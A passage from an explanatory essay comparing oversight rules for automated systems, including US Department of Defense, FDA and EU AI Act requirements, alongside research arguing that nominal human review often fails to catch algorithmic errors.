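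| To whom | Senior Pentagon officials, unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver | FDA reviewers | For most listed uses, the company assesses itself and keeps records for regulators |
| By what test | Realistic testing, with no set number of operators | Simulated use by at least 15 people from each user group | No specific trial with users |

The Department of Defense has had interface requirements since *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, adds that the interface should be understandable, "such as by clearly indicating" which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. A Patriot screen built to that standard might have warned the tactical director that a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. The 2023 version also requires technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. Scharre (2023) connects this addition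 with the spread of deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain.

According to a summary by the Department of Defense, a weapon must have demonstrated its suitability "under realistic conditions". The directive doesn't specify how many operators should take part or how many errors they may make. Senior officials review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but Breaking Defense reported that the deputy secretary can waive these reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior reviews. Aegis and Patriot do this in their automatic modes, so the reviews probably would not have covered the weapons in the best-known accidents, although the interface and testing requirements would have.

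These requirements may change, because a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive. The memorandum also bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). A supplier who discovered a dangerous interface after delivery would therefore have to persuade the military to stop using it.

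A newer Pentagon memorandum on defences against drones goes further in principle. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that under the memorandum, signed on 28 September 2026, delivering a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right training and staff. But the memorandum also stops the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves time on hardware tests, but a less experienced crew or a shorter training course could affect operability as much as a new component, so reviewers would need to treat those as material changes too.

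The FDA's guidance is the most specific about the trial. Manufacturers first identify the critical tasks, in which an error could cause serious harm. People from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients at home, receive the training that real users would get and then have time to forget some of it. They then perform the critical tasks with the final design in realistic surroundings. The manufacturer's own staff should not normally take part as participants. After any error, testers ask the participant what happened, and the manufacturer must either change the design or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The guidance is not binding, so companies can use another method, but they still have to convince the FDA's reviewers.

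Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems. If one user in five makes a certain mistake, a group of 15 has a 96% chance of including at least one person who makes it (1 − 0.8¹⁵). For a mistake that one user in 100 makes, the chance is only 14%. Even if all 15 perform a task perfectly, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. The trial is therefore useful for finding and understanding design flaws, but it can't establish that the error rate is low. A single session also can't show whether users will still be paying attention after six months without a fault.

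Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring or credit scoring. The Act excludes military systems. Companies must design high-risk systems so that overseers can interpret the output, ignore or reverse it, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law.

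Companies must test a high-risk system against metrics they define in advance, but Article 14 does not require them to measure how well overseers catch the system's errors. A company might supply a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias without watching anyone use them. Technical standards could still fill this gap before these duties take effect.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Like a matching report from a second Patriot battery, the second confirmation adds little if both people mistake the same close resemblance for a match.

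### Whether people can do what oversight rules ask

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight in a 2022 article. He concluded that people generally cannot do what such policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safer than they are. The policies also help an agency avoid responsibility, because it can blame the employee who approved the result. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that an agency can set it up in advance by requiring an employee's approval in its policy.

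*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the phrase "human in the loop". A remotely controlled robot sends sensor readings to a controller and receives commands back, so a person can join a real loop and change what the robot does. Software that recommends whether to grant a loan usually has no such return path. A company can advertise a human in the loop without saying what that person sees, when they can step in or whether stepping in makes any difference. The paper compares this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental virtues.

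A review of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the person and improve it when the person was better. For example, if a machine makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, and its reviewers correct five of them but replace 20 good results with wrong ones, the total rises to 25 errors. The review also found that people with AI generally did better than people alone, so it does not show that oversight is useless.

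A reviewer in name only can also cause a decision to lose a legal protection. Wilson and colleagues note that the EU's data-protection law gives people certain rights only when a decision rests "solely" on automated processing. The AI Act partly closes this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of many high-risk decisions, even if a person took part. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security forbids staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* (2026) reports that a revised directive requires human oversight for high-impact uses but lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements where the law allows.

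The best reply to these critics is to make the duty depend on measured performance. A rule could require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that its reviewers catch a stated share of planted errors at the expected workload. The agency could then repeat the test during use and give each reviewer fewer cases whenever the catch rate fell below that share. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, which would help an agency decide when to test again. Green himself proposes a similar rule, which would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works and submit it for public approval before they use the algorithm.

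This would answer much of the criticism where testers know the right result, as with a mislabelled X-ray or a dangerous command. It works less well for decisions such as whether to release a prisoner on parole, where experts disagree and nobody can learn what would have happened otherwise. Testers could still plant factual mistakes in the file, such as another person's criminal record, and count how many reviewers notice. Reviewers who missed them would have failed at the easier part of the job, but even those who found them all might still defer to the algorithm about whether the prisoner is dangerous.

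Oversight can also have purposes other than accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may want an official who can hear their objection and change the decision, even if that official makes no fewer errors than the software. An agency that keeps reviewers for this reason should give them time to hear objections and not count their approval as a safeguard against the software's mistakes unless it has tested whether they catch them.
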